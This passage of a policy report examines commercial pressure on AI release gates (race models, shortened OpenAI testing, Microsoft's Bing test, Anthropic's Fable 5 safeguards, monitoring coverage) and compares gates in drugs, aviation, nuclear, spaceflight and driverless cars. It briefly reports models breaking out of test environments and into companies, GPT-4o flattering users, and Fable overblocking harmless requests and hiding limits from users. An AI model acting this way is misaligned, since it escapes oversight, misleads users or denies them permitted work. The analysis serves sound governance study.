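More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and in most cases so does adding more teams. Greater differences in skill make it less likely, because a team then gains relatively little by being careless. Surprisingly, it is also dangerous for every team's capability to be public, because the leading team then sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

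The main criticism of the model is that each team makes one choice and can never respond to the others, which is why Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it as static in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything, whereas a company that launches a month after its rival can still sell its product. The percentages in the table therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk from an actual launch, though the direction of the pressure is plausible.

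Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change their speed at any time. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Starting level with safety, the companies do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing forever if

yearly hazard from racing ≥ (1 − *g*) × growth rate of profits when both race

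If safety advances at half the top speed and profits would grow by 20% a year, the companies prefer a joint slowdown only when racing carries a hazard of at least 10% a year (0.5 × 20%) of ruining them both. A biological attack that killed thousands of people but left both companies in business would not count toward this hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if companies care about losses to society.

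Their results are more hopeful than those of Armstrong and colleagues in one respect. When the danger to the companies themselves is high enough, two purely selfish companies will hold back without any government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the idea that racing is always the best strategy, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think.

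The two models also lead to different conclusions about openness. In the static race, a team cuts safety when it learns how close its rival is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Companies launch AI models repeatedly and watch each other's launches, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. It supports telling outsiders about capable AI models before release.

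In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a game designed to resemble an AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game don't have a safety team or a reputation to protect, so the result is better evidence about the incentive than about how a company would handle it.

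### Keeping a promise at the launch

A company usually writes its gate long before any launch depends on it. Suppose a four-week delay would cost $308 million, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the gate will ever cause one. The expected cost of promising to follow the gate is then about $31 million. In return, the company gains trust from employees, customers and regulators, and rivals may follow its example. If the gate later requires a delay, the company faces the full $308 million after it has already received many of these benefits, so even a promise it made sincerely can look like a bad bargain.

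When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, a board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he ordered them to ignore him if he asked to be untied. Anthropic's promise never bound the company in that way, because its board could change the policy whenever it wanted.

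Industry leaders have since asked for a collective solution. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A shared rule would make it easier for each company to be careful, but it could also keep new competitors out.

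### OpenAI's shortened tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that staff had squeezed the framework's tests into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one unnamed person said. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, put the time for safety testing at nine days.

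A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the single week but said it was long enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. This was a good precaution because a bad result wouldn't force the company to cancel the launch. But the team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results, and the fallback would help only if somebody recognised a bad result before the launch.

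OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. None of these accounts suggests that GPT-4o broke this rule, which concerned the results of the tests and not their length, so this is a case of shortened testing rather than a skipped condition. OpenAI also had more than 100 outside red-teamers examine GPT-4o, but their work ran from early March to late June, well past the launch, and the system card appeared only in August. The company denied cutting corners, but its representative summed up the lesson as "Let's not do it again," and the company promised more time in future.

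Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days to examine the new model o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says sources attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central relays that the short deadlines applied to both outside testers and OpenAI's own staff.

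Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates how much testing OpenAI dropped. The company said it had automated much of the work, and a computer can repeat in hours what once took people weeks. Automation helps less with trials that need human participants, and it doesn't give experts time to think about a strange result. People involved in the tests described them as less thorough, so efficiency doesn't explain all the time saved.

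OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned (specially trained) versions of its models for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that an ordinary test misses. But the Financial Times also found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

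Within a week of the report, OpenAI published a new framework that no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. Other experts praised the new version for its clearer risk categories. The evidence that testing was shortened is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from unnamed people. OpenAI probably skipped the tests of fine-tuned models before it dropped the requirement, but outsiders would need the test records for each model to be sure.

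Later that April, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it launched the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no release test for flattery, so the case shows haste, or perhaps too much trust in numbers, rather than a decision to skip or shorten a written condition. It also illustrates a weakness of user trials as a safety check, since people may well prefer a model that flatters them.

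### Microsoft's Bing test in India

The most serious allegation is that Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told this. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In 2023, Microsoft described the board's job as reviewing models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. Kokotajlo said the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the test. The New York Times published his account in June 2024, and the NZ Herald carried it.

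Microsoft's spokesperson disputed the account at the time, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft had told Semafor in 2023 that it started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models", but that doesn't show whether it added GPT-4 two years later. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, supports Kokotajlo. By its account, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board of directors.

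If Kokotajlo and Hagey are right, Microsoft skipped a condition, and this is the clearest such case in this section. Even a small test exposes real users to a model, and the review was meant to happen before that. There is less evidence about the motive. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* cites a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing despite OpenAI's warnings that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers. That suggests Microsoft was in a hurry, but the report describes it ignoring a partner's advice, not skipping a required review.

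The episode also shows that a developer's gate may depend on a business partner. Even if OpenAI had followed its own procedure perfectly, its model could still have reached the public early.

### The backlash against Fable 5

Anthropic faced a different kind of pressure in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that also blocked harmless requests. If a user raised a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity or biological weapons, Fable showed a notice and passed the conversation to an older, weaker model. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes a user who got a refusal after asking about mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher, found that the model would not even answer "hello". He suspected that the biological topics in his chat history caused this.

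Anthropic said it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" and to block most biology questions at first. It promised to reduce needless blocking and to offer biologists access without these safeguards. In effect, it had chosen to launch with a crude safeguard instead of waiting for a precise one. A delay would have cost Anthropic revenue, whereas overblocking put much of the burden on biologists and other users. Overblocking still serves the gate's purpose better than launching with a safeguard that lets dangerous requests through.

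A second safeguard caused more anger because users couldn't see it. Anthropic had made Fable less helpful with developing advanced AI, and wrote in the system card that this intervention would "not be visible to the user". Researchers complained that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its abilities. Some suspected Anthropic of hampering its competitors. The company told Wired that it had "made the wrong trade-off", Futurism reported, and announced within about a day of the launch that it would make the limits visible.

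This was a partial reversal, since Anthropic made the limits visible but didn't say it would remove them. It doesn't show that Anthropic skipped or shortened a condition. Visible limits make it easier to find out which requests trigger them, but hidden ones damage honest work and prevent outsiders from checking the model, so the change was probably an improvement. The speed of the reversal is still informative, because customers who can't do their work complain at once and can move to a competitor, while the people a safeguard protects usually don't know that it has protected them. A developer that responds only to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its safeguards over time.

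### Whether developers admit more users than they can oversee

Critics sometimes claim that companies add users faster than they add the capacity to monitor them, and commercial incentives make this plausible. OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If a hypothetical company spent $4 billion a quarter on computing for customers, monitoring all of it at that rate would cost $800 million every quarter, more than twice the one-time cost of the four-week delay. A company could therefore save more by monitoring less than by launching early, and fewer people would notice.

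To show that a company's monitoring had not kept up with its growth, an outsider would need user numbers and monitoring coverage for the same product over the same period. Suppose a company grew from 100 million to 150 million users while the share of activity it monitored fell from 95% to 80%. If activity per user stayed the same, unmonitored activity would rise from the equivalent of 5 million users' activity to that of 30 million. The outsider would also need to know whether the company had raised its threshold for flagging activity.

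No developer appears to have published such figures. OpenAI's August 2026 account of its monitoring gives the computing cost and the kinds of work the system covers, but not the number of users or the share of their activity it checks. Before that summer, the company concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployment, which it considered the riskiest uses, and did not monitor every use of a model with tools.

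Most of the known failures involve models that AI developers were using internally. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that when Claude models broke into three companies during tests, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI said that missing safeguards inside the laboratories may have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't name any.

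The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that developers have run powerful models internally without adequate monitoring. It is unknown whether they have also admitted too many customers. Without figures, developers can't expect outsiders to take their word that monitoring has kept up, though the lack of figures isn't evidence that they have admitted too many.

### Delays that companies accepted

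AI companies sometimes slow development or restrict a release despite commercial pressure. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, and Axios reported that OpenAI's framework required this until the right safeguards were in place. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, giving up sales to everyone outside a small group.

OpenAI's wider measures that summer also slowed its research. Besides the two-week pause in training, the company stopped research models from running code or using tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August, many tasks were still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Gioino reports that the company paused training again in September after another model got out of a test environment.

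Outsiders cannot calculate what these delays cost OpenAI. A two-week pause would cost $154 million if it postponed the launch of the model in the earlier illustration by two weeks. But a company can use a pause to prepare other work, and OpenAI had not published a launch date for Astra against which to measure a delay. Still, OpenAI's decision to pause its largest training run suggests that speed was not its only concern.

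These examples fit Fudenberg and Koh's model quite well. Agents that break out of a test environment expose their developer to lawsuits, investigations and attacks on its own systems, so the developer bears much more of the harm than it would if a customer used its model to make a weapon. OpenAI's pauses also came after the break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger public. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for safety when it expects to suffer from a failure, but weaker evidence that it will do so when only others would suffer.

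Outsiders also see an uneven sample of release decisions. Companies announce delays that make them look responsible, while shortened tests usually become known only when employees talk to reporters. If a company quietly delays a release by a week, or quietly decides not to delay it, the public may never find out. Counting the known cases would therefore give a poor estimate of how often companies give in to commercial pressure.

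### The argument that delay does harm

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks think that delaying a public release can make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that a developer shouldn't delay a release unless it also slows development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps using the withheld model to build better ones, and the public falls further behind.

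A dangerous AI might come about when a company uses a model internally to help build its successor. If that model has harmful goals, or serves only a few people, it may pass those goals or loyalties on to the successor. By the time the successor is ready for release, it could be too capable for its developers to test reliably or to control. A release gate would then come too late, because the decisive step was deploying the earlier model internally.

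A wider gap also gives governments and the public less time to understand what the models can do, and it leaves a few employees with abilities that nobody else can match. Outside researchers can't study the strongest models or use them for safety work. According to the post, a limited release to selected partners probably wouldn't solve most of these problems.

The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic first used Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to the post, and released Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks later. If cyber ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated that February, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in 15 weeks. A four-week delay would add about 15% to the gap, which seems a small increase to accept for repairing a serious flaw in the safeguards. Several such delays in a row would be harder to justify if the company kept developing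 at full speed.

The post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially for biological weapons, where defenders may struggle to keep up with attackers. A public release also lets competitors use the model for their own AI research or train on its answers, which speeds up the race. The post calls this perhaps the largest drawback of early release, though its guess is that the benefits are greater. That guess depends on weighing misuse by customers against the dangers of secret development, and no experiment has measured either.

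The argument is therefore strongest against long release delays that don't slow internal work. It is much weaker against a short delay to repair a known flaw, and it doesn't support cutting tests to meet a launch date. A company under commercial pressure could easily cite the case for early release and ignore the case for slowing internal work. A footnote in the post goes further and favours releasing models publicly before using them for AI research, at least when they are close to automating it. A developer that accepted this would give up its private head start, which may be worth more to it than four weeks of sales.

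## Release gates for drugs, aircraft, reactors, rockets and driverless cars

For decades, regulators in other industries have decided when a new drug, aircraft or reactor is safe enough for wider use, under pressure from companies that lose money while they wait. Their record is longer than AI's, and it includes gates that held for years and others that failed disastrously.

### Drugs and the limits of a trial

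In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a new drug on people and, later, whether it may sell the drug. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a phase 1 trial lasts several months and gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, whom researchers monitor for side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years and provides most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs get through the first phase, 33% through the second and 25% to 30% through the third, so 6 or 7 in 100 get through all three. The FDA can stop a trial by placing a clinical hold on it, though it rarely does.

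Even a phase 3 trial is too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000. The chance that at least one of 3,000 participants has it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26%. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect.

The FDA therefore relies on monitoring after approval, when doctors and manufacturers report problems. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* found that the agency later took safety action on 130 of 560 new drugs, or 23%, over a median of 12 years. These actions ranged from safety announcements to withdrawals.

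Monitoring is of little use to a regulator that can't act on the results. Before 2007, the FDA could withdraw a drug but do little else without the manufacturer's cooperation, according to Psychiatric Times' *Last Minute Drug Approvals Linked to Postmarket Safety Issues*. A law passed that year let the agency require safety plans and fine companies that ignored them. A plan can limit a drug to patients who have regular laboratory tests and are listed in a central registry, much as vetted access limits who can use an AI model.

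### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline, originally 12 months for an ordinary drug and later 10. Drugs that fill an urgent need have a six-month deadline. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it could lose some of the fee money that paid its staff.

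In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved within two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. They first reported that 14% of these drugs had severe problems, meaning a withdrawal or the strongest kind of warning label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA pointed out errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. About 13 of the 88 drugs therefore had severe problems, compared with about four if they had had the lower rate.

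The FDA rejected the conclusion too. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Another official, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline and couldn't replicate the study's numbers, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. In the corrected figures, only 28% of the drugs fall near a deadline, so the two sides were evidently counting differently.

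A follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), tested the idea on more years of data, starting with when approvals happened. Once the six-month deadline was in place, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending urgent drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Approvals had not bunched in the sixth month before the deadline.

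Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. It's less certain that haste caused the safety problems, because reviewers may have left the hardest drugs until last. The 2008 study found no sign that drugs near the deadline were inherently riskier, and the 2012 study adjusted for the disease and the drug's novelty, but neither could assign deadlines at random. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers under pressure may neglect the final work on warning labels and risk-management plans. If so, a deadline can weaken a gate without anyone waiving a condition. OpenAI's advisory group was in a similar position when it had little time to study the results for GPT-4o.

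In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, introduced vouchers for much shorter drug reviews, promising some companies a decision within one to two months. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new* reported that two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the scheme, at least one of them after looking into its legality, and that a third took on the job. The White House also granted vouchers to companies that agreed to cut their prices, a condition unrelated to drug safety. By November 2026 the FDA had quietly shelved the scheme, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. Officials who have to sign personally, and may have to defend the decision in court, have a strong reason to refuse a doubtful approval.

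### Cancer drugs approved before the proof

The FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease before there is proof that it helps patients. Under accelerated approval, a company shows that the drug affects something that probably predicts a benefit, such as tumour size. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if those trials fail. This resembles releasing an AI model on early test results and promising to finish the slow tests afterwards.

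AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) covers 46 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, while 22% had left the market and 15% were still awaiting a decision. The agency must therefore have fully approved at least nine drugs without a demonstrated benefit. Doing so also reduces its leverage, because a company with regular approval has less reason to finish further trials. By the stricter measure of whether patients lived longer, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a benefit in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials, or 33%.

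Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. They estimate that early access added 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months per patient. But three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew.

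The FDA has become faster at correcting its mistakes. The time before an ineffective cancer drug left the market fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Even 3.6 years would be extremely slow for AI, where a model may have several successors within a year.

### Aircraft that the manufacturer helps to certify

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Only test crews fly the aircraft before the design is certified, and afterwards the number of people exposed grows as fast as the manufacturer can deliver aircraft. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company they are supposed to check pays their salaries.

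FAA guidance from 1988, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites, accepts a catastrophic failure only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But someone must first decide which failures are catastrophic. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it placed the failure in a less serious category that required less analysis.

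The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). Congressional investigators blamed production pressure, wrong assumptions about MCAS and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. They also criticised the use of Boeing employees for certification work and the company's influence over the FAA (Plane & Pilot, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*).

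Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, and a prominent new system would have made that training more likely. A Senate Commerce Committee report also describes "relentless" schedule pressure on MAX production staff, and an engineer who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing the same engines to pass.

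The FAA could have stopped Boeing but wasn't always willing to. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

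The FAA later took back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing, stopping the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. CAPA's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025) reports that the agency also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month from January 2024, which directly limited how fast public exposure to the aircraft could grow.

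In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found production quality comparable in both sets of weeks over eight months, and returned the task to Boeing in July. This is an unusually direct test of whether a company's staff apply a gate as strictly as the regulator does. However, Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and it covered how well Boeing built each aircraft, not design faults such as MCAS.

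Regulators can ground aircraft easily, but repairs are slow. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, Boeing completed nearly 1,000 test flights before the FAA approved the MAX 10, the largest MAX. Older MAX aircraft must get some of the MAX 10's protections against faulty sensor readings by October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

### Reactors at 5% power

A new reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors also watch it start up. The operator loads the fuel, starts a chain reaction and tests the plant at up to 5% of full power. The operator then raises the power in steps, often to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and completes the tests at each level before going higher. Vogtle 3 in Georgia took about 12 weeks in 2023 to go from its first chain reaction to full power.

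Running a reactor at low power reduces the size of a possible accident, though the neighbours are still exposed to some hazard from the first day. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, at first about 6.5% of the power it was running at. A plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat would have to remove about 195 megawatts just after a shutdown from full power, but only about 10 after a shutdown from 5% power. It would also contain far less radioactive material after a short test than after years of operation.

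The NRC has closed this gate when it needed to. In September 1981 it licensed the Diablo Canyon plant in California for low-power tests. It suspended the licence two months later, before any fuel was loaded, because the company had used the wrong drawings to design supports against earthquakes.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a less encouraging case. Local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, which the plant needed to run at full power. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a company's own plan could be enough, and in 1989 it licensed Shoreham for full power. By then the owner had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which had cost about $6 billion and never ran above 5% of full power. Local opposition kept the plant from operating even though the federal regulator had relaxed its condition.

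Since 2025, the US government has been pushing for faster reactor approvals. Reviews had been slow, and the one for NuScale's first small reactor design took about three and a half years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, with limits on the fees it can collect to enforce the deadline. The order also gave the NRC until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. Carpenter and colleagues studied a similar combination of deadlines and fees at the FDA, and the NRC may also rush decisions before deadlines as the FDA did. In June 2025, Trump dismissed one of the five NRC commissioners without giving a cause, which made the regulator less independent.

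A second order set up a programme that let the Department of Energy authorise test reactors itself, bypassing the NRC, with the goal of starting at least three by 4 July 2026. The department also promotes nuclear power, so it has an interest in the reactors' success. The deadline is a national holiday, which is a poor basis for a safety schedule. Test reactors are usually small, though, which limits the possible damage.

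*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because the damage from a failure could exceed what ordinary compensation can cover. It argues that a superficial approach to risk management contributed directly to the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A company can follow every prescribed procedure and still miss a danger the procedures leave out. US law caps what nuclear companies must pay after an accident, so they would bear only part of the cost of a very large one.

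### Six waivers before Challenger

NASA, the US space agency, controlled the release gate for its own space shuttle. Before each flight, contractors and managers at four levels had to certify that the shuttle was ready. Each flight put few people at risk, with crews of two on the first four flights and up to eight later. NASA declared the shuttle operational after those four flights, although it was still learning how the vehicle behaved.

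The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. NASA originally required the second ring to work as a backup if the first failed, but waived that requirement in 1983 after engineers found that the backup might not work. In April 1985 hot gas burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then imposed a launch constraint, which meant the shuttle should not fly until engineers had resolved the problem or someone had justified an exception.

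Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and then for Challenger's final flight. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the senior managers responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold made the rings less flexible. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

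The shuttle's 24 successful flights had given NASA little reason for confidence. With a 1% chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 0.99²⁴, or 79%. Even with a 4% chance, it would be 38%. Damage to the rings was better evidence of the risk than the number of safe landings. The rings had heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights.

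*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, attributes the waivers to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from a standard as acceptable. She found that NASA's staff repeatedly noticed damage, formally acknowledged a greater risk, studied the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched. Each safe return made the next exception easier to justify. By her account, managers followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers, and did not knowingly break the rules to save time.

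Charles Perrow, another sociologist, objected that Vaughan gave too much weight to culture and too little to power and production pressure. Events the night before the launch partly support him. Thiokol's engineers had not come to accept flying in such cold, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat". Vaughan would reply that NASA expected engineers to prove their case with numbers, and Thiokol's had few.

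Vaughan's explanation accounts better for the months of waivers, and Perrow's explains why the engineers lost the argument on the last evening. In 2003 the investigators of the Columbia accident found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. But Vaughan's term is easy to apply to any accident in hindsight. To know how dangerous accepted deviations usually are, one would also have to count those that never led to an accident.

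The early warnings that OpenAI's staff underestimated before the Hugging Face break-in resemble the beginning of Vaughan's sequence. But no public record shows OpenAI repeatedly and formally accepting the risk, so calling this normalisation would be premature.

### A permit for each kind of driving

California's gates for driverless cars are the closest to a staged software release. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a human driver, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. The Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The permits also specify where the cars may drive, so a company can expand to one kind of road or one city at a time.

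California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023. Three weeks earlier, a human driver had hit a woman in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV acted partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which the DMV needed to know about to judge the risk properly. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that its staff had tried to play the video, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise had pointed it out.

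Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, expanded more gradually. It grew south from San Francisco in steps and started freeway rides in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Later that month, the DMV extended Waymo's permit to the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). Waymo still needed the utilities commission's approval to serve San Diego.

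Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars had trouble with construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

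The DMV responded on 11 November by excluding freeways from Waymo's permit, but the public learned of the change only on 17 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had tried to correct the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways.

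The DMV imposed only a partial suspension, so Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV also acted before anyone had been hurt in the November incidents, while the FAA had waited for a second crash. A partial suspension makes early action easier because it harms the company less than a full one. The return in July was probably premature, though, since the same kind of mistake happened again within four months.

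Public crash reports let outsiders follow some of this. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded that year by 19 November. Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet, so the count alone doesn't show that its cars are less safe than others. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, although its crash rate per mile was falling. Crashes would triple, for example, if a company drove five times as many miles with 40% fewer crashes per mile. Crash counts may also leave out a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything.

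### The gates compared

The table compares the five sectors with frontier AI. The row on rockets describes the shuttle before Challenger, and the last cell uses Anthropic's release of Mythos and Fable as its example.

| Sector | Who holds the gate | Power to stop | Ability to recall | Incident reporting | People at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The FDA, partly funded by company fees | Can halt trials and refuse or withdraw approval | Often takes years | Required of manufacturers, voluntary for most doctors | 20–100, several hundred, 300–3,000, then all patients |
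| Aircraft | The FAA, which delegates work to manufacturers | Can refuse certification and ground a fleet | Grounding is immediate, repairs can take years | Required, with separate accident investigators | Test crews, then passengers on every aircraft delivered |
| Reactors | The NRC | Can refuse a licence or order a shutdown | Shutdown is quick, but contamination is not reversible | Required | The same neighbours throughout, as power rises from 5% |
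| Shuttle | NASA itself | NASA's managers | None once the boosters ignite | Internal, and incomplete at the top | Two per test flight, then up to eight |
| Driverless cars | Two California agencies | Can suspend or narrow a permit | Fast, by order or software update | Required for crashes, and public | Test drivers, empty cars, then passengers by area |
| Frontier AI | The developer's executives | The company's board, and in Europe the Commission | Fast on the developer's servers, impossible for published weights | Limited legal duties | About 50 organisations, then 200, then the public |

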